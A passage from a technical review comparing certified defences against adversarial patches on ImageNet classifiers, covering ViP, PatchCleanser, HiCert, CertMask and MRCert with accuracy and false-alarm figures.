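| Strips, ViT-Base (Salman and colleagues) | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% |
| Strips, MAE ViT-Base (ViP) | 70.4% | 45.0% | 40.3% | 35.6% |
| Strips, MAE ViT-Large (ViP) | 74.1% | 48.3% | 45.4% | 39.3% |
| PatchCleanser, ViT-Base | about 84% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |

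Masked pre-training adds one to two points to the ViT-Base, much less than the roughly ten points gained by replacing the convolutional network with a transformer. The ViT-Large adds more, even though Li and colleagues used only every fifth strip for it.

PatchCleanser far outperforms ViP because it hides much less of the image. Against a 3% patch, its two masks together cover at most 19% of the image, while keeping only a strip 19 pixels wide visible hides more than 90%. However, the defender must choose PatchCleanser's masks in advance for a maximum patch size, and the guarantee fails if the patch is larger. The voting procedure doesn't depend on the patch size. Li and colleagues report no results for PatchCleanser's method with a masked autoencoder, although the pre-training might suit it too.

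### Later patch certificates

HiCert has the highest certified detection figures. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested it with an MAE classifier in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*. They point out that ViP's rule guarantees an alarm only when the predicted label changes, so if the classifier already mislabels the clean image, an attacked version can keep the same wrong label without raising an alarm.

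HiCert also raises an alarm if the classifier's confidence under any mask is below a threshold τ. It can then certify an image that the classifier mislabels under some masks, if the confidence in each wrong label is below τ. When a mask covers the adversarial patch, the classifier gives the same output as it would for the clean image under that mask. That output is either the correct label, which differs from the attacker's label, or a wrong label with confidence below τ. Both cases trigger the alarm.

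| Rule, 32×32 adversarial patch | Certified detection | False alarms on correctly labelled clean images |
|---|---|---|
| ViP's rule | 69.3% | 16.0% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% |

Clean accuracy is 82.5% in every row, so at τ = 0.8 HiCert certifies almost every image that the classifier labels correctly. However, it also rejects nearly half of them when there is no attack. A detector that always raised an alarm would certify everything, so certified detection figures mean little without the false-alarm rate. ViP's rule scores lower here than the 74.6% in Li and colleagues' paper, probably because HiCert's masks are aligned to pixels instead of tokens and have to be larger.

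The best recovery results with a complete proof still come from PatchCleanser's method. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) raised certified recovery against a 3% patch from 58.1% to 62.3% by training the classifier on images with masks placed where they did the most harm. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art for images with one label.

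*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masks and reports a recovery rate of 75.5% against a 2% patch, compared with the 64.9% it quotes for Saha and colleagues' method. Wherever the patch is, six of the masks hide it. If the classifier's predictions on the masked images disagree, the defence returns the label that occurs exactly six times. The paper's theorems prove that the masks hide the patch, but not that this vote returns the right label. An attacker who controls the remaining predictions could make a wrong label occur six times as well, so the 75.5% is not yet a proven recovery rate.

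A certificate for a clean test image doesn't tell a user whether the answer for an incoming image is safe, since that image may already contain an adversarial patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses up to four masks at once to certify such images too. It guarantees a correct, certified answer both before and after an attack for 38.7% of ImageNet images when the patch is 16×16, and for 15.6% when it is 32×32.

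### Patches and faint perturbations

All of these proofs need some views of the image that the attacker has not touched. If the attacker changes every pixel by one brightness step, every masked image and every strip contains altered pixels. The model's answer on any of them could then change, so a patch certificate gives no protection against faint changes spread over the whole image.

An ℓ2 certificate covers small changes anywhere in the image, but not the large changes a patch can make. On a 0-to-1 scale, turning a black 32×32 square white changes 3,072 colour values by 1 each, an ℓ2 norm of about 55. The largest radius in the ImageNet comparisons of smoothed classifiers is 3, which is reached by turning just three pixels from black to white. Spread evenly over the square, a perturbation of norm 3 changes each value by only about 14 of 255 steps, far less than a printed sticker can. Neither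 the patch certificate nor the ℓ2 certificate covers an attack that combines a sticker with faint changes to the rest of the image.
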